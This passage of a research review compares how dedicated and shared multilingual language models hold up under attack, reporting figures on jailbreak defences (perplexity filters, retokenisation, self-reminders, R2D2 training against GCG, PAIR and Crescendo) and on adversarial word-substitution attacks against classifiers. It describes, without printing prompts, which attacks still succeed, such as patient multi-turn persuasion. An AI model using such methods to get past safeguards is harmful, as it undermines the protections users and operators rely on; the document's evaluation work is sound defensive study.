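The perplexity filter relies on GPT-2, an English model. It would probably assign ordinary sentences in the office's language as high a perplexity as it assigns an attack, so the office would need a filter model trained on its own language. A dedicated text generator such as Goldfish could be used for the filter even if it is too weak to serve as the assistant.

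Retokenisation was the most effective of the four defences that need no retraining, but it partly works by making the model misunderstand the request. One model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant reply. Applicants' honest questions would be misread in the same way. Attacks still succeeded up to 60% of the time against some of the weakest model families.

Self-reminders helped most in models that were already fairly safe. They did little in the weaker families, and the attack success rate for MobileLLaMA rose slightly. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports much larger reductions for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, from 50% to 10% and from 45% to 5%, though it used only 20 prompts per model. A reminder can only work if the model has already learned the safe behavior, and safety training in a small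 language may not have taught it that.

Mazeika and colleagues developed R2D2, a training method that keeps a pool of attacks, strengthens them as training proceeds, and teaches the model to refuse them. In their own test, the GCG attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2, compared with 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 for general conversation, while a comparable model without this training scored 6.5.

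Wang and colleagues trained their three models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, against the SimpleAdaptive attack, which then stopped working altogether. Several other attacks that rely on templates or odd strings almost stopped working too. PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time, and Crescendo worked nearly as well as before. Someone who patiently tried to talk the grants office's assistant into drafting a false notice would therefore meet little more resistance than before the training.

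## Working out what each added language costs

Conneau and colleagues coined the term "curse of multilinguality" when they built XLM-R. They trained models of a fixed size on more and more languages. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved results, especially for languages with little text, because the model could reuse what it had learned from the others. Beyond 15, each language had a smaller share of the model's parameters, and results got worse across all languages. Average accuracy on the sentence test fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Widening the model recovered part of the lost accuracy.

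In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2024), Chang, Arnett and colleagues, who also built the Goldfish models, measured the help and the harm on a much larger scale. They trained over 10,000 models covering more than 250 languages, and varied how much text each language had, how much they added from other languages and how similar those languages were. A moderate amount of text from other languages helped languages with little text about as much as having up to 33% more text of their own. At best, a language with 10 MB would do as well as if it had about 13 MB. As the amounts of text grew, the added text began to do harm, and languages with plenty of text always did worse in a shared model. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model covering very many languages may not be the best choice for any of them.

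The study's largest models had 45 million parameters, about half as many as XLM-R base has outside its embeddings. If adding languages hurts a model by using up its capacity, models this small will run out early, and a larger model should be able to take in more languages before its performance drops. The study is therefore good evidence about models the size of the smaller Goldfish ones, but only weak evidence about the shared multilingual models that an office would download.

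### Too little room or too little text

A model can get worse at a language when others are added because its parameters now have to handle those languages too, or because the developers kept the training budget fixed, so each language received less text. A bigger model would have more parameters for the languages to share, but each language would still have less text.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, trained small encoders on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. The set-ups varied in whether the total amount of text stayed fixed or grew, whether the languages got equal or realistic shares of it, and whether the researchers tested all the languages or a fixed group of ten. In four set-ups, every measure of quality fell as they added languages. In the other four, at least one measure held steady or improved,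 and these were generally the ones where the tested languages kept most of their text.

Larger models show much the same pattern. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40% of the text, while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers increased the share of small languages, the loss on English rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute this rise to the noisier text of small languages and find no significant curse of multilinguality at this scale.

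However, the smallest languages in a web crawl contribute very little text when sampled in their natural proportions, so it isn't surprising that adding them didn't worsen performance in English. The grants office can't infer from this result how well such a model would handle one of those languages.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*, removed differences in text quality by translating one collection of educational web pages from English into French, German and Spanish. They trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 515 billion tokens in total. The table gives average accuracy on reasoning and comprehension tests in each language.

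| Training languages | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.56% | – | – |
| English, French | 54.86% | 39.80% | – |
| English, French, German | 54.39% | 38.59% | 37.09% |
| English, French, German, Spanish | 54.58% | 38.53% | 37.58% |

Wang and colleagues see no significant sign of the curse, and they are clearly right about English. But the French score fell 1.3 points as German and Spanish were added. Guessing would score roughly 30% on the French tests, so the drop is more than a tenth of the model's lead over guessing. With only one model of each kind, the drop could also be due to chance.

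The set-up favours sharing in two ways. The English-only model went through its 63 billion tokens about eight times, while the four-language model went through the whole collection less than twice, so the English-only model had less to gain from its extra training on English. The text also had the same content in all four languages, so a fact learned in one could help with the others. Few small languages have a translation program good enough to produce such a collection.

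The cleanest test of crowding uses *pixel language models*, which receive text as images and so need no vocabulary or embedding table. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 86 million parameters on 4, 8 and 16 languages. Every language had the same amount of text and training in each model. Results in the original four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian) were worse on all five benchmarks with 16 languages than with 4. Lack of text can't explain the decline, although the training batches also had to grow with the number of languages.

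They then trained a 16-language model with 307 million parameters. It beat all the smaller pixel models, including one trained on English alone, on every benchmark for those four languages. On a set of English tasks, the English-only model scored 78.7, the small 16-language model 73.3 and the large one 79.6. (The English-only model had seen four times as much English, so crowding accounts for only part of the gap between the two small models.) Kesen and colleagues conclude that extra capacity mitigates the curse. Their results show that a model 3.6 times as large more than makes up for the loss, but not how much the extra languages hurt the large model, because they didn't train a 4-language model at that size. Such a model might have done better still.

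In *SambaLingo*, Csaki, Li and colleagues (2024) took the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is mainly an English model, and continued its training separately for nine languages, including Arabic, Hungarian and Thai. They report that one model trained on all nine did about as well as nine separate models that together took nine times the compute.

That would be a remarkable saving, but none of the separate models is a dedicated model in the usual sense, because a quarter of the further training text for each was English. Some of the tests were also too hard to reveal a difference, since two models that are both close to guessing will get similar scores. At one stage the Arabic model scored 29% on a reading test with four possible answers, where guessing scores 25%.

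### How much larger the model has to be

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and its amount of training text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted one that includes the number of languages, using models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and mixtures of up to 50 languages:

loss ≈ L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

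K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in each language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited size, and the last term is the loss due to limited text.

Suppose developers double the number of languages without enlarging the model, and every language keeps the same amount of text. Crowding worsens the size term by increasing it about 8% (a factor of 2^0.11 ≈ 1.08), while help from the other languages improves the text term by reducing it about 3% (a factor of 2^−0.04 ≈ 0.97). Conneau and colleagues had described the same two effects without separating them in this way.

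To keep the loss where it was with r times as many languages, the model has to grow by a factor of r^(0.11/α). Longpre and colleagues work this out for four times as many languages, which takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. Quadrupling is doubling twice, so the factors for a single doubling are the square roots:

- parameters: √1.4 ≈ 1.18
- total text: √2.74 ≈ 1.66
- compute: 1.18 × 1.66 ≈ 1.96

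A model has to be about 18% larger each time the number of languages it covers doubles. The text per language can fall by about 17%, because the total amount of text grows only 1.66 times while the number of languages doubles.

By the same formula, extending a model with 125 million parameters from one language to the nine that Batho Pele AI covers would require about 1.7 times the parameters, or 213 million, and a little over half as much text in each language as the original model used. That is a small increase for eight more languages, since nine separate models would have 1,125 million parameters in total.

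The saving in training compute is much smaller. Compute nearly doubles when the number of languages doubles, so training one model for two languages takes almost as much compute as training two single-language models. This is hard to reconcile with the ninefold saving that Csaki and colleagues report, unless their tests missed a real difference in quality.

The formula also explains why the larger pixel model recovered so easily. Going from 4 languages to 16 should require a model 1.4 times as large, and Kesen and colleagues used one 3.6 times as large. A model with about 120 million parameters might have been enough, but this is only a guess because their design differs so much from the models the formula is based on.

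The formula is least reliable for languages with little text, where it is most needed. Longpre and colleagues gave every language in a mixture an equal share of the training, however little text it had, and the formula treats repeated text as new. Most of their mixtures contained only widely used languages. A language with 10 MB of text can't supply half the text that English would need, so the other languages in its mixture will probably matter more than the average exponents suggest. Their models all had the same vocabulary size, so the formula also leaves out the extra resources a larger vocabulary requires.

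### Starting from an existing model

An office can also continue training a shared model on its own language, rather than train one from scratch or use the shared model as it is. Longpre and colleagues compared continued training with training from scratch, using models of 2 billion parameters. Starting from a model trained on 420 languages gave lower loss at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

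The Goldfish languages with the most text have about 200 million tokens. A team would have to train on that text more than 700 times to reach even the lower figure, and the model would stop learning anything useful from it long before then. So for practically every small language, continuing to train a shared model should give better ordinary results than training a new one from scratch.

A large starting model also makes better use of scarce text. Csaki and colleagues gave the 7 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 further training with equal amounts of computing, enough for 40 billion tokens with the smaller model and 4 billion with the larger. On the reading test, the larger model scored 78% in Arabic and 82% in Hungarian, against 29% and 33% for the smaller. Much of that ability must come from the original English training, since the larger model was trained on only a tenth as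 much new text. Even 4 billion tokens is 20 times what the best-supplied Goldfish languages have, so it's uncertain how well this approach would work for them.

### Which languages to combine

The cost also depends on which languages share the model. To measure how much one language helps another, Longpre and colleagues trained a model on a single language for 42 billion tokens. They then counted how many tokens a model trained half on that language and half on a partner needed to reach the same loss:

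transfer score = (84 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion

If the partner language contributes nothing, the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the original language, and the score is 0. If the model reaches the same level after 75.6 billion tokens, the score is +0.2. A negative score means that the partner language hindered learning.

Language pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, so even a partner in the same script was a hindrance on average. But related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Often one language helped another without being helped in return, except when the two shared both a script and a family. Most of these scores are estimates, since the researchers measured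 only about 80 pairs directly and predicted the rest from other training runs.

Longpre and colleagues think a common script helps mainly by letting languages share tokens. Chang and colleagues found instead that similar grammar mattered most and that overlapping vocabularies added little. The pixel models have no tokens to share, and adding four languages in the Latin script hurt the original four about as much as adding four in new scripts. This result fits Longpre and colleagues' explanation, but the test is weak because English was the only original language in the Latin script.

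Foroutan and colleagues tested whether a group of mostly Slavic languages gained more from being trained alongside a large amount of English or Russian text. The two helped equally when they supplied up to half the training text. At 60% or more, Russian was slightly better, and a mixture of both was best. A regional model should probably include English alongside the largest related language. A model for isiZulu, isiXhosa and English would fit these findings well, since isiZulu and isiXhosa are closely related and all three languages use the Latin script.

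### How little room languages need in principle

The measured costs come from models as developers actually train them. Bafna and colleagues asked how much room many languages would need in an ideal model. They consider the vectors that a model produces for whole texts or concepts, and measure capacity by the number of dimensions in those vectors. Their measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An ideal multilingual space must meet three conditions:

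- Concepts have the same similarity ranking in every language as in a high-quality reference space. If "grant" is closer to "payment" than to "school" in the reference space, it must be so in every language.
- Each concept lies closer to its own translations than to any other concept in any language.
- No two points have a similarity above a fixed limit, which is less than 1. Without this condition, a model could place all translations of a word at a single point and meet the other two at no cost.

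They prove that the number of dimensions needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Part of the proof is a recipe. Take the reference vector for a concept, attach a second vector that stands for the language, and rescale the result to length 1. If both parts have length 1 to begin with, the similarity of any two points is simply an average:

similarity = (similarity of the concepts + similarity of the languages) / 2

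Suppose any two different concepts in the reference space have a similarity below 0.9, and any two different language vectors have a similarity between 0.9 and 0.99. The same concept in two languages then scores at least (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95. Two different concepts score less than (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.95, even within one language. Translations of a concept are therefore always closer to each other than to any other concept. Within a language, the language similarity is always 1, so concepts keep the similarity ranking they had in the reference space.

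What remains is to fit in enough language vectors. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 dimensions can hold 7,000 of them, roughly one for every language in the world. One dimension is common to all the vectors and keeps them similar enough. The other 29 point in random directions. The chance that a random pair breaks the limits is about 3.3 in 100 million, and 7,000 languages form about 24.5 million pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is

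24.5 million × 3.35 × 10^−8 ≈ 0.82.

Since the average is below 1, at least one arrangement must have no bad pairs. By the same calculation, three more dimensions are enough for 14,000 languages. XLM-R base has 768-dimensional vectors, so 30 dimensions would be about 4% of its width.

The theorem rules out one explanation of the curse, that the vectors are too narrow to keep many languages apart. It doesn't cover how a model turns text into the right vector. For that, the model has to learn the words and grammar of every language, which requires body parameters and training text. The proof also assumes that all languages express the same set of concepts, but real languages have some concepts of their own.

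Trained models also don't seem to follow the recipe. In the one set-up where quality held up across all languages, information about language took up as much as half of the small encoders' available dimensions. It also overlapped heavily with information about meaning, while the recipe keeps the two at right angles.

### What goes wrong with ambiguous words

Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, looked for signs of crowding inside trained models. They used pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", for which people had rated how closely related the two uses of the word are. The more closely related people judge the two uses to be, the more similar a good model's vectors for "lamb" should be. The tests used 672 English pairs and 812 Spanish pairs, and covered 20 monolingual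 and four multilingual models.

The multilingual models did worse than the monolingual models in both languages. They scored 0.16 lower than monolingual models with the same total number of parameters, on a scale where 1 means the vectors predict people's ratings perfectly. This comparison slightly favors the monolingual models, because a multilingual model with the same total usually has a smaller body.

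Trott and Rivière then checked for three kinds of limit:

- **Crowded vectors:** the vectors for words in a sentence pointed in more similar directions, which leaves less room to separate meanings.
- **Weaker attention:** the models drew less on the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated", but only in Spanish.
- **Split words:** the vocabulary broke more words into several tokens.

Together, the three measurements explained the scores so well that knowing whether a model was multilingual added nothing. This supports the idea that covering more languages hurts models in specific ways. However, the evidence is only correlational, and one correlation is the opposite of what the idea predicts, since models that attended more to the deciding word did worse. Split words are also a vocabulary problem, which a developer can reduce without enlarging the model's body.

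These results are compatible with the theorem. An ideal model has the capacity for thousands of languages, but trained models use their capacity inefficiently. The tested models came from older families such as BERT and XLM-R, so newer ones may do better.

### Deleted weights and altered inputs

One result appears to show that a second language makes a model more robust. Daras, Raoof and colleagues (2022), in *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure*, compared bilingual versions of GPT-2 with equivalent monolingual ones. They damaged the models by deleting random weights, removing the smallest weights and adding random noise. The bilingual models kept more of their quality. A mathematical analysis of simple linear models suggests this happens because learning several varied tasks can make what a model has learned less sensitive to damage.

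This kind of robustness is useful to an engineer who wants to compress a model or run it on faulty hardware. An attacker at the grants office, however, leaves the model's weights intact and searches for the wording that will do the most harm.

Suppose one fraud filter relies on a single clue with a weight of 1, and another relies on ten clues with a weight of 0.1 each. In a typical fraudulent message every clue has a strength of 1, so both filters give it a score of 1. Deleting one weight reduces the first filter's score to 0 but the second's only to 0.9. If someone instead rewords the message so that every clue drops to 0.4, both scores fall to 0.4, and the second filter's tolerance of deleted weights doesn't help. The second filter would do better against an attacker who could weaken only one clue, so robustness to deleted weights and robustness to attack may sometimes go together, but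 only an attack on the bilingual models could show whether they do.

None of the other studies includes an attacker either. They measure loss, accuracy or the arrangement of vectors on ordinary text. A model made 18% larger when its number of languages doubles may keep the same loss and still become easier to fool. Even the ideal space of Bafna and colleagues does not by itself protect a model from attack. In their recipe, attaching the language vector halves the gap in similarity between two concepts in the same language, from 0.1 to 0.05 in the example above, and all three conditions still hold.

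If superposition does make models vulnerable, the overlap between language and meaning in trained encoders is also the kind of interference an attacker could use. Kesen and colleagues have released the pixel models, which would allow a fairly direct test. Attacking the versions with 4, 8 and 16 languages would show how adding languages affects robustness at a fixed size, and attacking the two 16-language versions would show how extra size affects it when the languages stay the same.

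## Comparing dedicated and shared classifiers under attack

Lent made the broadest direct comparison of dedicated and shared models under attack, in up to 70 languages. Researchers had never tested model security in most of those languages.

### Eight models, two datasets and two attacks

Of the 70 languages, 29 are lower-resourced, 33 medium-resourced and 8 higher-resourced, according to an existing ranking of how much data each language has. The classifiers sort sentences by topic. One dataset, Taxi1500, has Bible sentences in six topics, with 860 for training. The other, SIB200, has sentences from Wikimedia sites such as Wikinews and Wikivoyage in seven topics, with 701 for training.

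In each language, Lent fine-tuned four Goldfish models (trained on 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of text) and four shared models (mBERT, XLM-R base, XLM-R large and Glot500), with three random seeds for each combination. If every language had all eight models, this would give 70 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 3,360 classifiers. Some languages lack one or more of the models, so the total is somewhat over 3,000.

The main attack is a multilingual version of TextFooler, which replaces a text's most influential words until the classifier's label changes. The original finds synonyms using English word vectors built for that purpose. Lent used fastText, which has word vectors for 157 languages, and accepted any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.6. Words that occur in similar contexts don't always mean the same thing, so some of the replacements were antonyms. The attack changed about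 14% of the words on average, or three words in a sentence of 21.

The second attack translates each sentence into Zulu and back. It makes only one attempt and doesn't use the classifier's output, so it is much weaker than the first.

In the human check described earlier, 93.75% of the 80 altered sentences kept their label. With so small a sample, the true share of altered sentences whose label changed could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. All 80 came from SIB200 and the word-replacement attack, so the check did not cover the altered Bible sentences or the translated ones.

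The table gives results for the word-replacement attack in the 45 languages that all eight models cover. The averages combine Lent's figures for the three groups of languages, and accuracy after attack is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Taxi1500: clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy after attack | SIB200: clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
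| Goldfish, 5 MB | 49% | 84% | 8% | 40% | 87% | 5% |
| Goldfish, 10 MB | 52% | 82% | 9% | 50% | 83% | 8% |
| Goldfish, 100 MB | 61% | 71% | 18% | 83% | 53% | 39% |
| Goldfish, 1 GB | 66% | 71% | 19% | 88% | 44% | 49% |
| mBERT | 60% | 70% | 18% | 82% | 50% | 41% |
| XLM-R base | 66% | 60% | 27% | 88% | 40% | 53% |
| XLM-R large | 70% | 62% | 27% | 89% | 34% | 59% |
| Glot500 | 59% | 56% | 26% | 76% | 43% | 44% |

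The two smallest Goldfish models get almost no answers right after the attack. Lent argues that size can't be the only thing that matters, because Glot500, which covers the most languages, sometimes resists the attack as well as or better than XLM-R large, the largest model.

However, Glot500 misclassifies more unaltered sentences. The attack skips those sentences, so the ones it targets are probably easier for the model to classify. On SIB200, Glot500 has a slightly lower attack success rate than the Goldfish model trained on 1 GB, but the Goldfish model classifies more sentences correctly after the attack (49% against 44%). On the Bible sentences, Glot500 classifies more correctly after the attack (26% against 19%). Its low attack success rates are therefore weak evidence that covering more languages makes a model safer.

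The better models differed much less under the attack that translates text into Zulu and back. On SIB200, it succeeded about 14% of the time against both sizes of XLM-R and against Glot500, and 16% against the 1 GB Goldfish model. Lent warns that security tests based on translation alone may underestimate the danger from a more targeted attack.

### Separating size, text and languages

The next table compares pairs of models that differ mainly in one respect. It shows how the success of the word-replacement attack changes from the first model to the second in the eight lower-resourced languages that all the models cover.

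| Models | Main difference | Taxi1500 | SIB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base → XLM-R large | Larger body | 54% → 58% | 44% → 39% |
| Goldfish 100 MB → 1 GB | More text | 62% → 65% | 56% → 50% |
| Goldfish 10 MB → 100 MB | Larger body and more text | 77% → 62% | 84% → 56% |
| mBERT → XLM-R base | Different text, larger vocabulary | 63% → 54% | 57% → 44% |
| XLM-R base → Glot500 | More languages, larger vocabulary | 54% → 52% | 44% → 42% |
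| Goldfish 1 GB → XLM-R base | Many languages instead of one, different text and design | 65% → 54% | 50% → 44% |

Despite its larger body, XLM-R large was easier to fool than XLM-R base on the Bible sentences, though harder to fool on SIB200. Neither change means much on its own. Lent reports a spread of 0.15 around both Bible averages. If this is the standard deviation across languages, as seems likely, the standard error of the difference between two averages of eight languages is about

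0.15 × √(2/8) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points,

which is more than either change in the table. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because both models faced the same languages and some of the variation would cancel out.

The results are clearer for the 30 medium-resourced languages. On SIB200, attack success fell from 41% to 34% with the larger model. The spread was only 5 points, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so differences between languages can't explain the 7-point drop. On the Bible sentences, success rose from 62% to 64%, well within the margin of error. The larger model therefore seems to have helped only on SIB200. Developers pretrained each size only once, though, so part of that gain could still be luck.

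In the medium-resourced languages, increasing the Goldfish models' training text from 100 MB to 1 GB without changing model size reduced attack success on SIB200 from 54% to 45% but left it at 73% on the Bible sentences. On this evidence, a dedicated model gains about as much robustness from more text as a shared one does from a larger model body.

The attack itself may partly explain why neither helped on the Bible sentences. If it often changed a sentence so much that the original label no longer fitted, even a perfect classifier would appear to fail, and improvements would be hard to see. Lent left these sentences out of the human check partly because their language is often archaic and heavily stylised. That is a reason to give the SIB200 results more weight.

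The largest improvement came between the Goldfish models trained on 10 MB and 100 MB of text, which also differ in size. The additional text alone may account for a good part of it. Doubling the text from 5 MB to 10 MB, with model size unchanged, lowered attack success on SIB200 by about 4 points across the 45 languages. At the same rate, a tenfold increase (about 3.3 doublings) would lower it by roughly 12 points, compared with the actual drop of 31. On the Bible sentences, the same calculation accounts for 9 of the 11 points.

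This extrapolation is very rough, but it doesn't rule out a real effect of size among the smallest models. That would fit the spam tests by Howe and colleagues, in which models with fewer than 100 million parameters were much easier to fool. The two smallest Goldfish models classified only 40% to 50% of the SIB200 sentences correctly before any attack, so an office would have reason to reject them even without considering attacks.

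mBERT and XLM-R base have bodies of the same size and cover about the same number of languages. Even so, attack success was 9 to 13 points lower against XLM-R base. The difference must come from something else, such as its web text, its larger vocabulary or the way its developers trained it. In these languages, choosing the better of two shared models with equal bodies mattered more than choosing the larger version of XLM-R.

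Glot500 covers over 400 more languages than XLM-R base, but its body is no larger. With Glot500, attack success was 2 points lower on both datasets in the lower-resourced group, but 3 points higher on SIB200 across all 45 languages. The extra languages did not reliably protect the languages that XLM-R base already covers. Glot500 mainly helps with languages that XLM-R leaves out.

### What the language groups leave out

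Lent's coverage tables list the eight lower-resourced languages in this comparison as Gujarati, Kannada, Kyrgyz, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and two entries for Norwegian, which use the same test sentences. These are not the languages with the least text, since all of them have enough for a 1 GB Goldfish model. An office whose language has 50 MB of text can learn little from their averages.

The results for all 70 languages are more useful here. The 100 MB Goldfish model exists for 26 of the 29 lower-resourced languages, and attacks on it succeeded 64% of the time on SIB200. Since the average was 56% in the eight languages above, it must have been about 68% in the other 18:

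(26 × 64% − 8 × 56%) / 18 ≈ 68%

The same calculation gives about 53% for Glot500 in the 21 lower-resourced languages outside the group of eight. Glot500's clean accuracy is lower (71% against 79% across all the lower-resourced languages that each model covers), but it gets more answers right after the attack (about 36% against 28%). The two averages cover slightly different languages, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the shared model is safer where text is scarce.

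Lent's conclusion is best supported as practical advice about the models people can download today. The smallest dedicated models are very easy to fool, and XLM-R usually holds up better than even the largest Goldfish models. The explanation that dedicated models have too few parameters is less certain. It may be right for those with 39 million, but XLM-R base beats the ones with 125 million although its transformer body is no larger. Lent acknowledges that the study has no true like-for-like comparison, since nobody has built dedicated versions of BERT or XLM-R for all these languages.

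### Dedicated models that beat multilingual BERT

Lent also writes that the 100 MB and 1 GB Goldfish models are more secure than mBERT, despite having fewer total parameters. The 1 GB model was clearly more secure on SIB200, where attacks succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 50% for mBERT. The 100 MB model did slightly worse than mBERT there, and all three were practically equal on the Bible sentences. Under the translation attack, both Goldfish models did better than mBERT on SIB200, with attack success rates of 18% and 16%, compared with 24%.

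An earlier study, *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?* (Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil, 2021), found a much larger advantage for a dedicated model, in English. It compared mBERT with the original English BERT on question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Both models have the standard 12-layer body, so the comparison comes close to testing a dedicated model against a shared one of equal size.

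The attack adds a false sentence to the passage. A program writes this sentence by turning the question into a statement and filling in a random name of the right kind. If the question asks which artist painted a mural, the added sentence might credit the mural to a government office. Two English speakers who saw only the passages spotted the added sentence, or correctly said that there was none, 95% of the time.

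The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100), which measure how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The questions come from SQuAD, a standard English dataset.

| Added sentence | English BERT | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 89.0 |
| False answer, original question wording | 39.3 | 13.0 |
| False answer, one name in the question changed | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| No answer, original question wording | 87.2 | 67.8 |
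| No answer, one name in the question changed | 76.9 | 62.5 |

mBERT was slightly better before the attack and much worse after every version of it. Even a sentence with no answer in it cost mBERT 21 points, while English BERT lost nothing.

Rosenthal and colleagues then tested mBERT with questions, passages and false sentences in seven languages. False sentences lowered scores the most when they were in the language of the question, even if the passage was in another language. In the worst case, the average score fell from 52.1 to 7.5. English false sentences were also unusually effective, whatever the language of the question. The team had fine-tuned this version only on English questions, so this effect could come from fine-tuning as well as from the large share of English in pretraining. But it persisted when they added training questions in six other languages.

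A shared model can thus have a weakness that a dedicated model avoids. An applicant writing to the grants office in a local language could add an English sentence, and a shared model might give that sentence too much weight. A dedicated model trained on one language would have different problems with English, so the office should test both kinds of model on messages that mix languages.

Not every study finds mBERT weaker than XLM-R. Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, tested mBERT and XLM-R base on 13 pairs of a larger and a smaller language, such as French and Breton. The models had to find names in sentences or choose the right title for a section of a Wikipedia article. The researchers then replaced names and other words that the smaller language shares with the larger one.

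After training in the smaller language, mBERT lost an average of 5.4 percentage points on choosing titles and XLM-R lost 7.6. The two models lost about the same amount on finding names with both kinds of replacement at once (16.7 and 17.6 points of F1). XLM-R may show no advantage because these replacements follow fixed rules and don't search for each model's weak points as TextFooler does. Manafi and Krishnaswamy did not test any dedicated models.

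They also compared training examples in the smaller language with training examples in the larger one. When mBERT had learned to find names from examples in the larger language, it lost only 4.4 points on average after the combined replacement, but it had started lower. In Breton, the version trained on French fell from 74.3 to 72.8, while the version trained on Breton fell from 92.8 to 79.9 but still scored higher. In Asturian, the version trained on Spanish scored higher after the replacement, with 84.6 against 79.7. Borrowing labelled examples from a closely related language may therefore be a reasonable choice for an office that expects attacks, but a small drop in score alone doesn't justify it.

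### Regional models

A regional model might combine the advantages of both approaches, since it has fewer languages to cover and what it learns from one can improve its performance on the others. Lent tested three: IndicBERTv2 (278 million parameters), which covers 26 languages, mostly of India; SlavicBERT (180 million), which covers four Slavic languages; and CINO base (190 million), which covers eight languages of China.

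The smaller shared models didn't consistently beat dedicated models of similar size, and results varied by language. They sometimes equalled the large shared models but seldom beat them. Based on these results, Lent claims that sharing doesn't guarantee security.

The comparison is a little unfair to the regional models. For each language, Lent compared the single regional model with the best dedicated model and the best widely shared one. The best of several uncertain results tends to look better than a single result, even if all the models are equally good. CINO also did poorly in Kazakh because its training text was in Arabic script and the test sentences were in Cyrillic.

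CINO comes in several sizes, so it can be used to test whether a larger regional model is harder to fool. In *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2024) attacked the base and large versions in Tibetan. Tibetan writing separates syllables with a small mark, so their attack replaces syllables, whereas TextFooler replaces words. It chooses substitutes whose vectors point in a similar direction to the original's, and starts with the syllables where a change would affect the classifier most.

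| Task | Reported attack success, base → large | Clean accuracy, base → large | Approximate accuracy after attack, base → large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of news titles | 76.1% → 74.9% | 68% → 70% | 31% → 36% |
| Topics of news articles | 71.2% → 67.0% | 76% → 78% | 37% → 45% |
| Positive or negative opinion | 63.8% → 65.7% | 75% → 80% | 53% → 53% |

Cao and colleagues conclude from the success rates that robustness doesn't seem to depend on model size. But their rates appear to count every changed prediction, including those that were already wrong. If the attack had changed 76% of the base model's correct predictions, accuracy would have fallen by about 51 points, but it fell by only 36.

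The last column subtracts the reported drop in accuracy from the clean accuracy on a separate set of texts. By this measure, the large model was better on both news tasks and equal on opinions. Some of its advantage comes from higher clean accuracy, but on news articles it led by 8 points after the attack and only 2 before it. These results seem to favour size more than Cao and colleagues concluded, though they are limited evidence because they cover only one attack and one language.

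*TSCheater* (2024) adds a dedicated model, Tibetan-BERT, and attacks that replace syllables and words with similar-looking ones. When the attack replaced syllables, Tibetan-BERT's accuracy fell by 47 points on one task and 28 on the other. The small, base and large versions of CINO lost 53 to 57 points on the first task and 38 to 44 on the second. A less accurate model has fewer points to lose, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that Tibetan-BERT is more robust.

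*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), from the same project, describes a fixed set of Tibetan texts that researchers created by attacking Tibetan-BERT and then having people screen the results. The three sizes of CINO scored almost the same on these texts, averaging 0.56, 0.56 and 0.57. Texts designed to fool one model are a weaker test of another than a direct attack, so there could be larger differences between the sizes that these scores don't show.

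### Bangla models after adversarial training

The comparisons so far used models without any special defence. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained all their classifiers before attacking them. The classifiers label Bangla comments as positive, negative or neutral, using four datasets of about 2,000 to 35,000 comments each.

BanglaBERT and BanglishBERT are dedicated to Bangla, although BanglishBERT is designed for text that mixes in English. MuRIL and IndicBERTv2 are regional models for Indian languages, and XLM-R is the only model shared across a wider set of languages. The strongest attack, BAE, hides a word and uses a language model to suggest a replacement that fits the context. The table gives attack success rates after adversarial training.

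| Model | Type | Rewording | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | Dedicated | 16.3% | 37.4% | 58.6% |
| BanglishBERT | Dedicated | 18.9% | 39.6% | 64.2% |
| XLM-R | Shared | 15.5% | 29.9% | 50.5% |
| MuRIL | Regional | 9.2% | 20.6% | 40.2% |
| IndicBERTv2 | Regional | 16.7% | 33.0% | 57.7% |

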